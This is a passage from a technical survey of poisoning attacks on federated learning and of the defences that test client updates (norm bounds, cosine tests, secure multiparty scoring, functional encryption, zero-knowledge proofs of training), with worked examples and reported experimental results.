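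A model's final accuracy doesn't reveal a test's false-negative rate, which is the share of poisoned updates the test accepts. Suppose 90 clients send the same update u and ten attackers send −u. If the test accepts all 100 updates, its false-negative rate is 100%. But the average update is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 times u, so the model takes steps that are 20% shorter in the right direction and will probably end up about as accurate as it would have without the attack.

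For one attack tested by Choi and colleagues, ranking the tests by final accuracy would put the one that can't detect the attack first. The attack reverses updates without changing their length, so no norm bound can filter it out. The experiment also used 100 clients, ten of them malicious. With a bound based on the median, the digit recogniser still reached 98.1% accuracy after 500 rounds. It reached 96.6% with norm ball and 94.7% with the cosine test, although both of these can detect reversed updates.

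### A harmful component at right angles

Tests of direction catch reversed updates because these point the opposite way from honest ones. An attacker can avoid this by adding a harmful component to an honest update. Suppose the honest update is (1, 0) and the harmful component is (0, 0.75). The attacker sends (1, 0.75), which has length √(1 + 0.5625) = 1.25. Its cosine similarity with the honest update is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so it passes a test that requires at least 0.8.

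For a threshold c, the harmful component can be up to √(1/c² − 1) times as long as the honest one.

| Cosine threshold | Longest harmful component, relative to the honest one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 |
| 0.2 | 4.9 |
| 0 | Unlimited |

If the server also requires every update to have length 1, the attacker must shrink its update to (0.8, 0.6). With ten such updates among 100, the average is (0.98, 0.06). Training continues at almost normal speed, and the model moves by 0.06 in the harmful direction every round unless honest clients push it back, which they rarely do for the tail targets discussed earlier.

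A higher threshold would leave the attacker less room, but honest updates differ from one another too. Suppose each honest update has a shared part of length 1 and a personal part of length 0.75 that reflects the client's own data. Updates have thousands of entries, so the personal parts can all be at right angles to the shared part and to one another. Each honest update then has length 1.25, a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the shared direction and a distance of 0.75 from it, just like the attacker's update.

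If the server uses the shared direction as its reference, none of the four tests can distinguish the honest updates from the poisoned ones. Whatever threshold the server chooses, it will either accept or reject them all.

The difference appears only when the server adds up the updates. The personal parts of 90 honest clients point in different directions, so their sum has a length of only 0.75 × √90, or about 7.1. The harmful components of ten attackers all point in the same direction, so their sum is longer, at 7.5. A test that checks one client at a time cannot detect that ten updates share a component.

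The Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks exploit this spread among honest updates. A Min-Max attacker starts from the average honest update and adds the largest harmful component that keeps the result no farther from any honest update than the two farthest-apart honest updates are from each other. In the example, two honest updates are √(0.75² + 0.75²) = 1.06 apart, which allows a harmful component of about 0.75. Min-Sum instead limits the total distance to all the honest updates, which allows about 0.74 with 90 honest clients. Either way, the poisoned update is no more unusual than some of the honest ones, so a test that rejects it will probably reject honest updates as well.

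In Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' version of these attacks, the attacker can see every honest client's update. Under secure aggregation, a real attacker would have to estimate how much those updates vary, for instance by training on data from the devices it controls. A poor estimate would make the attack weaker or easier to detect.

### Attackers who know the test

Choi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. Their attacker knows the test and its parameters, but not the honest clients' data or updates, and looks for the update that does the most damage while still passing the test. The table shows the models' accuracy after 500 rounds with 10% malicious clients. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The last row covers three simpler attacks (noise, reversed signs and false labels).

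| Test | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound based on the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| Norm bound based on public data | 45.4% | 58.3% | 18.9% | 12.2% |
| Norm ball | 96.5% | 79.8% | 30.8% | 29.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 86.3% | 71.4% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Any of these tests, simpler attacks | 94.7–98.5% | 86.2–87.3% | 84.4–93.2% | 77.0–79.9% |

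The simpler attacks did little damage whichever test the server used. Against the adaptive attacks, the norm ball test worked well on MNIST, but none of the tests protected the models for SVHN or CIFAR-10. The 12.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is barely better than the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes. Choi and colleagues don't report how many poisoned updates passed, but the false-negative rate should be close to 100% because the attacker looks only for updates that pass.

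These figures probably overstate the danger to a large deployment. Choi and colleagues propose a competing system, which checks updates against other clients' private data, and their results for existing tests depend on how strictly they set each test's threshold. Their attackers also made up 10% of the clients, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounds worked well against attacks of this kind when attackers controlled at most 1%. The table is still good evidence that a test's success against fixed attacks does little to predict how it will do against an attacker who knows the test.

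Cao and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion about using an update's direction. In their tests on one version of MNIST, FLTrust had an error rate of 4% when an attacker controlled 60% of the clients and had adapted its updates to FLTrust. Plain averaging had the same error rate with no attack. They report that FLTrust also withstood adaptive attacks on their other datasets when 40% to 60% of clients were malicious.

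Several differences between FLTrust and the cosine test could explain this. FLTrust's server trains on its own clean data in every round, while the cosine test takes its reference from the previous global update, which attackers may have influenced. FLTrust also weights each update by its cosine similarity with the reference, or by zero if the similarity is negative, so an update at nearly a right angle gets very little weight. Finally, FLTrust rescales every update to the length of the server's own. EIFFeL's cosine test includes this rescaling, but Choi and colleagues define theirs by the angle alone. An attacker could pass their test with an extremely long update, so the accuracies in the table may be lower than EIFFeL's version would achieve.

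Replacing a yes-or-no test with FLTrust's weights wouldn't remove the problem of the harmful component, because the honest and poisoned updates in the example would get the same weight. FLTrust also requires clean data. Cao and colleagues needed fewer than 100 examples, but found that the method works well only if these don't differ too much from the overall training data.

Some newer attacks aim for a moderate loss of accuracy instead of the largest possible one. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a method from control theory to steer the global model towards an accuracy the attacker chooses. In an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, an attacker controlling 20% of them reached a target accuracy of 55% without the server detecting it. The experiment tested rules for combining updates robustly, not proofs about individual updates. But the same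 strategy would suit an attacker facing EIFFeL, because a smaller effect requires updates that are less unusual and gives the operator less reason to suspect an attack.

### How many honest updates fail?

A server can always catch more poisoned updates by rejecting more updates overall, so a false-negative rate means little without the corresponding false-positive rate. For example, Xie and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, four or eight of them malicious and sending reversed gradients multiplied by ten. Kardam, an earlier filter that detects implausibly abrupt changes in gradients, rejected all the malicious gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. The model learned less than it would have from the server's small validation dataset alone.

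| Test | Attack or change in data | Poisoned updates accepted | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardam | Reversed gradients, multiplied by ten | 0% | Nearly 99% |
| Zeno++ | Reversed gradients, multiplied by ten | A minority | About 50% |
| Norm bound based on public data | Some clients have a new kind of data | Not reported | 100% of the clients with new data |
| Norm ball | Some clients have a new kind of data | Not reported | 100% of the clients with new data |

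Zeno++ rejected most of the harmful gradients and about half of the honest ones, but it still trained a much better model than Kardam did. It might reject a smaller share of honest updates in ordinary federated learning, where clients train for several steps and send a less noisy result. In this experiment, each gradient came from only 128 images and could be out of date by the time it arrived. But Xie and colleagues divided the data among the clients at random. If the clients' data had differed, more honest gradients would probably have pointed away from the server's reference.

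Rejecting honest updates also gives attackers more influence. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and have adapted their updates to the test. If the test accepts all 10 malicious updates but only 45 of the 90 honest ones, the attackers' share rises from 10% of the submitted updates to about 18% of the accepted ones (10 of 55).

The last two rows of the table come from Choi and colleagues, who started with 100 clients that had MNIST digits. At intervals of 100 or 250 rounds, either 20 of them switched to house numbers from SVHN, or 20 new clients with house numbers joined. The server kept its public dataset of MNIST digits. Both the norm bound based on this dataset and norm ball then rejected every update from the clients with house numbers, because they were far longer than the thresholds allowed. When 20 new clients joined the original 100, this meant a false-positive rate of at least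 17%, and the rejected updates came from the clients whose data would be most useful for training the model.

An honest client can usually satisfy a norm bound by clipping its update, as clients are supposed to do in RoFL, so these rejections are partly a result of how Choi and colleagues set up the experiment. Clipping helps less with the norm ball check. Shrinking an update that is at right angles to v brings it closer to v, but the distance never falls below the length of v. If ρ is smaller than that length, clipping can't make the update pass.

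The server could loosen the test, but attackers would benefit too. In the earlier example, suppose one honest client has unusual data and its personal part has length 1.5. Its cosine similarity with the shared direction is 1/√3.25, or about 0.55, so it fails a threshold of 0.8. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 admits this client but also lets every attacker double its harmful component.

This difficulty affects detection in general. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) argues that defences shown to work when clients have similar data perform poorly when their data differ, as is common in practice. Its method reportedly blocks every untargeted attack tried on differing data, with almost no false positives, and reduces the effect of backdoors. But it detects malicious clients by clustering, which requires comparing clients with each other, and EIFFeL can't do that.

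Few papers measure both error rates for tests that EIFFeL can run. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) evaluates detection by the share of honest clients it flags and the share of malicious clients it misses, alongside the model's accuracy and the attack's success. We would learn far more about norm ball, Zeno++ and the cosine test from these error rates, measured on clients with differing data and against adaptive attackers, than from final accuracy. The experiments would also need realistic numbers of attackers. The 2025 paper assumes by default that 30% of clients are malicious, hundreds of times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible for a large app.

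### Coordinated fake clients

One attacker can also pose as many clients. Suppose a norm bound stops an attacker from multiplying its update by 30. The attacker can instead register 30 fake clients and have each send an update at the bound. If the server selects all 30 in the same round, their updates together have the same effect as the forbidden update. All 30 proofs are valid because each update passes the test.

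Deshmukh also proposes using fake clients to plant backdoors on rare inputs, but tests neither this nor the attack on the median described earlier. Fake clients would let the attacker take part in more rounds. If there are 10,000 honest clients and the server picks 100 per round, one malicious client takes part in about 1% of rounds. An attacker with 100 fake clients has at least one in about 63% of rounds, and on average can push the model almost 100 times as far as an attacker with one.

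These numbers follow from random selection and don't depend on any weakness in RoFL's proofs, so the backdoor attack seems plausible even without an experiment. How far an attacker gets depends on how hard it is to register clients. Adding fake ones takes almost no effort if the system accepts anyone who connects, but is much harder if the app requires a verified phone.

Norm ball and Zeno++ are less exposed to manipulated thresholds because the server calculates both the reference and the thresholds from its own data, so fake clients can't change them by sending false reports. The cosine test is more vulnerable because its reference is the previous global update. If fake clients shift that update in a harmful direction, poisoned updates in the next round will be more similar to the reference, and honest ones less similar.

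In EIFFeL, fake clients also threaten privacy. Someone who controlled 33 of 100 clients, one more than the system tolerates, would have enough shares to reconstruct every honest client's update without the server's help.

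## What can catch a poisoned update that passes?

RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN test each client's update separately, so they can't detect when several updates share a harmful component. They also can't measure how an update affects the model's accuracy on data the server doesn't have. Other systems compare the updates with one another, or test each client's model on other clients' examples. A server can also limit how a poisoned total affects the model, without inspecting individual updates.

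### Comparing updates with one another

Suppose five clients send the single-entry updates 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40, where the 40 comes from an attacker, and the norm bound is 50. All five pass, and the average is 13.2. The median is 7, so the attacker would have little effect on a server that used the median instead. But no client can prove that its entry is the median, because that depends on the other four entries.

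Krum, another robust rule, has the same requirement. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours. Using two neighbours, 6 and 7 each score 2, 5 and 8 each score 5, and 40 scores 2,113. A variant called multi-Krum selects several low-scoring updates and combines them.

*Byzantine-Resilient Secure Federated Learning* (So, Güler and Avestimehr, 2020) presents BREA, a system that runs multi-Krum on hidden updates. Clients split their updates into Shamir shares, as in EIFFeL. In the earlier example, A shared 5 using the line 5 + 3x and B shared 12 using 12 + 9x. Client 1 holds the shares 8 and 21, client 2 holds 11 and 30, and client 3 holds 14 and 39. Each client squares the difference between its two shares and sends the result to the server, which receives 169, 361 and 625. These are points on the parabola 49 + 84x + 36x², whose value at x = 0 is 49, the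 squared distance between 5 and 12.

The server does this for every pair of clients, correcting false answers with Reed–Solomon decoding. It then chooses which updates to keep, and the clients add up their shares of those updates. In a test with 40 clients, up to 12 of which could send arbitrary vectors, So and colleagues report that the model converged about as fast as with federated averaging and reached comparable accuracy.

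The guarantee behind this result requires

N ≥ 2A + 1 + max(m + 2, D + 2T),

where N is the number of clients, A the number of attackers, m the number of updates selected, D the number of dropouts and T the number of clients that may pool their shares. With 40 clients and 12 attackers, the server can select at most 13 updates, so it discards more than half of the honest ones. Privacy then holds against at most 7 colluding clients. If all 12 attackers pooled their shares, they could read everyone's updates.

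### What the distances reveal

BREA's server learns the distance between every pair of updates as well as the total. These distances show which clients have similar data, and the server can learn much more if it knows some of the updates. Suppose one fake client submits (0, 0) and another submits (1, 0). An honest client's update (3, −4) is at squared distances of 25 and 20 from them. The first squared distance minus the second is always twice the update's first entry minus 1. Here the difference is 5, so the server can calculate that the entry is 3. Each additional fake client can reveal another entry. BREA's analysis excludes collusion between the server and clients, whereas EIFFeL's privacy guarantee covers it.

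BREA's check strings have the same weakness as EIFFeL's, so they would reveal small entries even without the distances. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) describes a later scheme that splits each update into parts to save communication. It uses a second round of secret sharing so that the server learns only the distances between whole updates, which multi-Krum needs, and not those between their parts.

### When attackers look more normal than honest clients

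Multi-Krum can catch more of the poisoned updates that lie far from the rest, but it can fail badly against coordinated attackers. In the earlier example, 90 honest updates each had a shared part of length 1 and a personal part of length 0.75, while ten attackers replaced the personal part with the same harmful component. The squared distance between an honest update and any other update, honest or poisoned, is 1.125, while the distance between two poisoned updates is zero because they are identical.

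With 100 clients and ten expected attackers, multi-Krum first scores each update by adding up the distances to its 88 nearest neighbours. An honest update scores 88 × 1.125 = 99. A poisoned one has nine neighbours at distance zero, so it scores 79 × 1.125, about 89. Because multi-Krum picks low scores first, it selects nine of the ten poisoned updates before any honest one. If it selects 77 in total, the most that BREA's guarantee allows here, the attackers' share rises from 10% to at least 12%.

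The server could treat suspiciously small distances between updates as a warning sign. Attackers could respond by adding different random noise to each update, which would leave less room for the harmful component. But honest clients with similar data also send similar updates, so the server would risk rejecting updates from, for example, a group of people who write in the same dialect.

Honest clients with unusual data also make attacks harder to detect. The convergence proof by So and colleagues covers only clients whose data come from the same distribution, and they acknowledge that a large distance could come from either an attack or different data.

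### Proving that the server filtered correctly

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a proof to show clients and outside auditors that the aggregator, which plays the server's role, filtered and averaged the updates correctly. The proof doesn't reveal the updates to them, but the aggregator sees every client's update in plaintext.

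1. Each client scales its update to a fixed length and publishes commitments to every entry and to the original length. It gives the aggregator the values inside the commitments.
2. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get a reference direction, and calculates each update's cosine similarity with it.
3. It commits to a 1 for every client that reaches a public threshold and a 0 for every other client.
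4. It multiplies each update by this hidden bit, restores the original lengths and averages the accepted updates. It then proves that it did all of this correctly.

Auditors don't learn which clients the aggregator rejected, or how many. This also deprives attackers of feedback that could help them stay just above the threshold.

The filter compares each update with one reference because a proof about every pair would grow with the square of the number of clients. Sorting also adds to the computation needed to prove the median or Krum. An ordinary sorting program chooses its next step based on which number is larger, but here the sequence of steps would reveal something about the updates. The proof therefore has to cover every comparison that might be needed, even those an ordinary program would skip.

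Lesaignoux and colleagues tested six attacks, including label flipping, Min-Max and Min-Sum, on handwriting, tweets and an artificial dataset. With their method, accuracy was on average 2.7 percentage points lower than without an attack, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. They don't report a comparison with norm bounds. With FLAegis, their earlier method, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, but FLAegis uses operations that are impractical to prove.

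On the handwriting data, the filter classified every client correctly under five of the attacks. Under Min-Sum, it classified about 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and about 81% when 40% were. The first figure is barely better than the 90% that a filter would get by accepting everyone. In the second case, if all the errors were accepted attackers, the filter would have let through nearly half of the malicious clients.

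The proof can't improve on these rates, because it shows only that the aggregator applied the filter. The filter also ignores each update's length, which the protocol restores after the check. The protocol would need a norm bound to stop a client from sending an enormous update in an acceptable direction.

This arrangement could suit a few hospitals that trust an institution with their updates but want evidence that it treats everyone's contribution fairly. In the tests, the proofs took minutes to generate and verify and required hundreds of megabytes of storage. The arrangement doesn't suit clients who need to hide their updates from the server, and Lesaignoux and colleagues don't cover secure aggregation.

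### Testing updates on other clients' data

SLVR, which Choi and colleagues propose, tests whether an update improves the model for other clients. It uses secure multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result from secret-shared inputs without seeing them. Each client splits its update and a small sample of its training data among a few computing nodes. The nodes run the test themselves, so the client provides no proof.

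Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious. For each client, the nodes pick a random committee of 21 other clients. They calculate how accurate the client's new model is on each committee member's examples, and subtract the accuracy of the previous global model. The nodes discard the five highest and five lowest of the 21 resulting scores, and average the rest. They keep the 90 clients with the best averages, then exclude any whose update is longer than a multiple of the median length.

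A malicious committee member can supply false examples to favour other attackers. Discarding the five highest and five lowest scores wouldn't be enough if all ten attackers sat on the same committee. But a random committee includes about two of them on average, and the chance of more than five is about 0.5%.

The table compares SLVR with the earlier result for a norm bound under adaptive attacks, again after 500 rounds with 10% malicious clients.

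| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound based on the median | 88.3% | 70.9% | 19.8% | 21.8% |
| SLVR | 97.4% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Gain in percentage points | 9.1 | 12.1 | 63.8 | 51.5 |

Against the simpler attacks, SLVR did about as well as a norm bound, except against noise on SVHN, where it did slightly worse. With 20% malicious clients, its accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 72% on CIFAR-10 and at least 83% on the other datasets.

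These gains are large, but the adaptive attacks may not have been equally strong. An attacker can calculate the best update against a norm bound directly, but against SLVR it has to guess from its own data how its update will score. Choi and colleagues' attacker submitted an update only if the update's accuracy would rank in the top half of honest models, although SLVR keeps the top 90%. An attacker willing to risk a lower rank might have done more damage. To compensate, the researchers let malicious committee members give any score they liked, including scores that real examples might not produce.

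SLVR probably lowers the false-negative rate for untargeted attacks, though Choi and colleagues don't report how many poisoned updates it rejected. It also limits the damage from the poisoned updates it accepts, because an update that greatly reduces accuracy on other clients' data is unlikely to rank in the top 90.

The committee's scoring is unlikely to help much against backdoors on rare inputs, which Choi and colleagues didn't test. Suppose a backdoor affects only sevens written with a bar, which make up one example in 10,000. If each committee member provides ten examples, as in their timing tests, the committee's 210 examples have only about a 2% chance of including a barred seven. Even if one member has such an example and gives the update a low score, that score will probably be among the five that the nodes discard.

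SLVR also rejects a fixed share of clients. If the server expects ten attackers and there are none, it still excludes ten honest clients in every round. The excluded clients are likely to include those whose data differ most from everyone else's, because their updates help the committee least. In the experiment where some clients switched from MNIST digits to house numbers, SLVR kept learning from both, but by then at least a sixth of all clients had house numbers. Choi and colleagues also turned off SLVR's norm bound for that test.

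### Who runs the nodes?

SLVR keeps the clients' updates, their training examples and the results of the tests hidden as long as fewer than half of the nodes are corrupt. If there are three nodes and two collude, they can reconstruct everything, including the training examples, which RoFL's clients never send out in any form. SLVR also needs several independent organisations to run the nodes, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues considered unrealistic for a company training its own model. Some of the clients could act as nodes instead, but Choi and colleagues leave this to future work.

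The computation is slow too. For 20 clients and an image classifier with 11 million parameters, the accuracy test took 58 minutes over a simulated long-distance connection, and the norm check added 14 minutes if it didn't run in parallel. Both times assume that the nodes follow the protocol. The nodes have to test each pair of a client and a committee member. With 20 clients, two of them malicious, each committee has five members, so there are 100 pairs. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, there are 2,100. The nodes can test many pairs at the same time, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that SLVR doesn't yet scale well.

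### Weighting updates with functional encryption

*VFEFL* (Cai, Han and Meng, 2025) avoids the extra nodes by using functional encryption. A functional key reveals only the result of one particular calculation on the encrypted data, in this case a weighted sum of the clients' models, whereas an ordinary decryption key reveals all of the data.

VFEFL compares clients with the server's data, not with one another's. In each round, the server trains a model W₀ on a small clean dataset and sends it to everyone. A client with the model W gets the weight

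y = ⟨W, W₀⟩/⟨W, W⟩,

or zero if this is negative. The client encrypts W, proves that it calculated y correctly and sends a share of the functional key. The server combines the shares, decrypts the weighted sum and scales it to the length of W₀.

With this weighting, a client can't gain influence by scaling up its model. If W₀ = (5, 0), the vector (8, 6) gets the weight 40/100 = 0.4 and contributes (3.2, 2.4). If the attacker multiplies the vector by 30 to get (240, 180), the weight falls to 1,200/90,000 and the contribution is still (3.2, 2.4). A client can push the sum at a right angle to W₀ by at most half the length of W₀. VFEFL therefore mainly limits the damage, although it also excludes clients whose models point away from the server's.

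However, Cai and colleagues apply the formula to whole models rather than updates. Suppose the global model is a vector of length 100, and one round of training moves it by 1 at a right angle to that vector. If the server's model and an attacker's model move in opposite directions, their cosine similarity is still 0.9998, so the attacker gets almost the same weight as an honest client. Comparing the updates instead would give a similarity of -1 and expose the reversal.

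Their theoretical guarantee is also weak, because it only ensures that the trained model eventually lies within 2‖W_opt‖ of the best possible model, W_opt. A model whose parameters are all zero is ‖W_opt‖ away, so it satisfies the guarantee without having learned anything.

VFEFL looks better in experiments. Cai and colleagues tested it on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its accuracy stayed high against all four attacks: random models, random models multiplied by the number of clients, an adaptive attack and label flipping. In the label-flipping tests 10% of clients were malicious, and in the others 20% were. Random models reduced accuracy by less than 0.1%. The other methods in the comparison failed against the multiplied models, but they didn't check the models' size. A norm bound would also stop that multiplication, and Cai and colleagues don't report how much accuracy VFEFL gains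 over one.

The server learns each client's weight y as well as the weighted sum. Cai and colleagues consider this harmless, which is plausible if the server is semi-honest, as they assume. But a malicious server could choose a W₀ with a single non-zero entry, and y would then reveal the corresponding entry of the client's model, up to a scaling factor. Privacy also requires at least two honest clients.

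For one round of training on MNIST, the server took about 27 minutes on a laptop to verify the clients' messages and decrypt the result. It spends most of the decryption time searching for small exponents, as in RoFL.

### Limiting what the total can do

A server can also act on the total of the client updates, which is all that secure aggregation lets it see. This reveals nothing new about individual clients and needs no additional parties. It can't lower the false-negative rate, because the poisoned updates are already in the total, but it may reduce their effect.

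SparseFed, which Ashwinee Panda and colleagues proposed in 2021, has clients clip their updates and also restricts which parameters change. The server adds up the updates, applies only the k largest entries of the total, and saves the rest to add to the next round's total. The server still has to enforce the clipping, for instance with a norm proof, because a malicious client could otherwise send a few entries large enough to be among the top k.

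Suppose the honest clients' average in each round is (0.50, −0.40, 0.02, 0.01), and an attacker adds 0.10 to the last entry. With k = 2, the server applies 0.50 and −0.40 and stores 0.02 and 0.11, so the backdoor has no effect in this round. This could help against attacks such as Neurotoxin, which avoid the parameters that honest clients change most.

But the stored entries build up, so if the attacker takes part in every round, the last entry reaches 0.44 in the fourth round, exceeds the honest clients' 0.40, and enters the model. An attacker who takes part only once may never get that entry into the model. SparseFed delays a persistent attacker, much like a norm bound, and the delay depends on how much the honest clients change the other parameters.

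In CRFL, which Chulin Xie and colleagues also proposed in 2021, the server shrinks the global model each round if its length exceeds a limit, then adds a little random noise to every parameter. To classify an input after training, the server makes many noisy copies of the model and uses their most common answer. A small change to the parameters can't much affect how many copies give each answer, so the server can prove for a given input that a sufficiently weak attack wouldn't have changed the result.

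In the simplest case, there are two labels and the noise on each parameter has standard deviation σ. If 84% of the copies vote for one label, no change to the model shorter than σ can overturn the majority. If 99.9% do, the limit is about 3.1σ. This holds for any attack, even one the server doesn't detect.

In Lycklama and colleagues' digit task, the noise needed would almost certainly ruin the model. The persistent attacker could move the model by up to 2.15 over 75 rounds. Ruling out any effect from a change of that length would take a σ of about 0.7, even with 99.9% of the votes. Across 44,426 parameters, the noise would have a total length of nearly 150, more than 250 times that of a typical honest update.

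CRFL's analysis gives better guarantees against an attack in a single round, because the shrinking and noise in later clean rounds gradually erase the attack's effect. That doesn't help against an attacker who attacks in every round, and backdoors on rare inputs got past the norm bound through such repeated attacks.

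## Would proving the training be stronger?

The checks described so far accept or reject a finished update, however the client produced it. A client could instead prove that it trained as instructed. The claim would then be

u = Train(w, D, s) − w,

where w is the current global model, D is a dataset that the client has committed to, and s is the seed for random choices such as the order of the examples. Train stands for the prescribed algorithm, including the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. If the server also enforces a norm bound, the algorithm ends by clipping the update.

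*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) formally defines such proofs for a model owner who wants to show that it trained a model to specification while keeping the data and the model secret. A federated client also wants to hide its data and its trained model, but everyone knows the starting model w.

### From one step to a whole round

Suppose a model has a single parameter w and predicts w·x for an input x. The global model has w = 2, and the learning rate is 0.1. The client has two examples, each with an input x and a correct answer y. In each step, the client calculates the error, w·x − y, multiplies it by x to get the gradient, and subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from w.

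| Step | Starting w | Example (x, y) | Prediction | Error | Gradient | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 9) | 6 | −3 | −9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.9 | (1, 2) | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.81 |

The update is 2.81 − 2 = 0.81. To prove it, the client commits to the examples and to the other numbers in the table, then shows that they satisfy the equations. The equations for the first step are 2 × 3 = 6, 6 − 9 = −3, −3 × 3 = −9 and 2 − 0.1 × (−9) = 2.9. The second step must start from the committed 2.9, or the client could continue from any number. The result must also match the update that the client submits for aggregation. With Pedersen commitments, the server can subtract the public 2 from the committed 2.81 without opening the commitment.

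Training a neural network works the same way on a larger scale. A forward pass through the layers produces the prediction, and a backward pass computes how much each parameter contributed to the error. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which suit arithmetic circuits. But many networks also apply a ReLU between layers, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an arithmetic circuit can't directly compare a number with zero.

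In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) solve this by having the client commit to the binary digits of each number z that enters a ReLU. These include a sign bit b, which is 1 if z is negative. The forward pass outputs (1 − b)·z, and the backward pass multiplies the gradient by the same 1 − b. If z is −5, the output is 0 and no gradient passes through. Because the circuit represents fractions as large whole numbers, the client must train in this arithmetic too, rounding after each multiplication to shorten the numbers. The digits also let the client prove that it rounded correctly.

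Because the client commits to the inputs and outputs of every ReLU, it doesn't have to prove the layers and steps in the order it computed them. It can stack similar matrix multiplications from the whole training run and prove them together. Combining N of them adds only an amount proportional to log N to this part of the proof.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that chains together proofs of the training steps. Each new proof shows that the latest step is correct and that the previous proof was valid, so a verifier only needs to check the last one. That proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, however long the training lasted.

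### The cost of a round

Garg and colleagues tested their proof on logistic regression, a much simpler classifier than a neural network. For 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, the prover took just under ten minutes, plus about an hour for an earlier phase that depended on the data but not the model.

For neural networks with about 10 million parameters, Kaizen took 15 minutes per training step with batches of 16 examples, while zkDL took less than a second with batches of 64. The comparison isn't fair because zkDL runs on a graphics processor, the networks differ, and Kaizen's prover also has to fold the earlier proofs into each new one.

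A federated client takes many training steps per round. Suppose it has 600 examples and goes through them five times. With batches of 16, this takes 190 steps, and proving them at Kaizen's speed would take about two days. With batches of 64, it takes 50 steps, which zkDL could prove in under a minute on hardware that phones don't have. By extrapolation, ACORN's norm proof for an update of this length would take about 45 minutes on a single laptop thread, regardless of the number of steps.

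If clients took only one step per round, they would have only one step to prove, but training would need many more rounds, which federated averaging was designed to avoid.

### Valid proofs from poisoned data

A training proof prevents a client from multiplying its update by 30, reversing its signs or steering it away from the parameters that honest clients change. But the client still chooses the data. If the client in the example changes the first answer from 9 to 0, the first gradient becomes 18 and w falls to 0.2. After the second step w is 0.38, so the update is −1.62 instead of 0.81. The proof is still valid because every equation holds.

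If the client can commit to any numbers, the proof may not rule out any update. A client can get the update of 18 from the first poisoning example by training correctly on the single data point (3, 66), which has an error of −60 and a gradient of −180. The circuit therefore also has to check that the data are in a plausible range, and the server still needs a norm bound. Attackers have less freedom with an image classifier, because pixels and labels can take only certain values.

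If the server weights clients by their number of examples, a client can also increase its weight by duplicating data. A training proof can confirm that the client used 3,000 examples, but these could be 100 examples copied 30 times.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that a prover who picks the seed can bias the model while running every step correctly. A malicious client could try thousands of seeds and keep the update that suits it best. The server could prevent this by choosing the seed after the client has committed to its data.

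Tan and colleagues' prover shows that the trained model is close to the best possible one for the committed data, instead of proving the training steps, so the size of the statement doesn't depend on the number of steps. The method works for convex problems, where the error has a single minimum and the prover can use the slope to bound the distance to it. For example, if the slope changes by at least 2 per unit of distance and is 0.1 at the current point, the minimum is at most 0.05 away. The method doesn't fit federated averaging well, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem and clients stop after a few passes, usually far from the optimum for their own data.

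### How much does this add to a norm bound?

The table compares the two proofs, assuming the server has set a suitable bound and the training proof doesn't include its own norm bound.

| Malicious update | Norm proof | Training proof |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update multiplied by 30 | Fails | Fails |
| Honest update with its signs reversed | Passes | Fails |
| Crafted update shrunk to the bound | Passes | Fails |
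| Update trained on false labels, within the bound | Passes | Passes |
| Oversized update trained on extreme values | Fails | Passes unless the circuit checks the data's range |

Used alone, a training proof would weaken attackers a lot, but a suitable norm bound already removes most of model poisoning's advantage over data poisoning. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests with such a bound, forcing attackers to train properly would have reduced their backdoor accuracy by at most 40% on common targets and at most half on rare ones. Attackers could have regained some of that accuracy by controlling more clients or designing their data more carefully.

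The benefit may be much larger against untargeted attacks. In Choi and colleagues' tests, attackers who calculated the most harmful update within a norm bound did far more damage than those who used false labels. A training proof would block the calculated updates unless the attacker could find data that produced them. But false labels are a crude form of data poisoning, and an attacker could instead search for examples whose gradients resemble the calculated update.

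Norm bounds already work well against untargeted attacks when very few clients are malicious, so proving the training would add protection mainly in small federations, where one dishonest member can be a tenth of the total. Members of small federations are also more likely to have the hardware to produce the proofs.

### Proving a low loss instead

A client can avoid proving the backward pass by proving only how well a model performs on some data. The usual measure is the loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. The value of such a proof depends on who chooses the data.

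In *ZKP-FedEval* (Commey, Appiah and colleagues, 2025), clients evaluate the global model on their own data and prove that the loss is below a public threshold. The server learns how many clients the model works for without seeing their losses. With a digit recogniser, each client needed less than half a second. But Commey and colleagues acknowledge that their circuit only compares the loss with the threshold and doesn't run the model. If the threshold is 0.5, a client with a loss of 2.3 can enter 0.1 and produce a valid proof.

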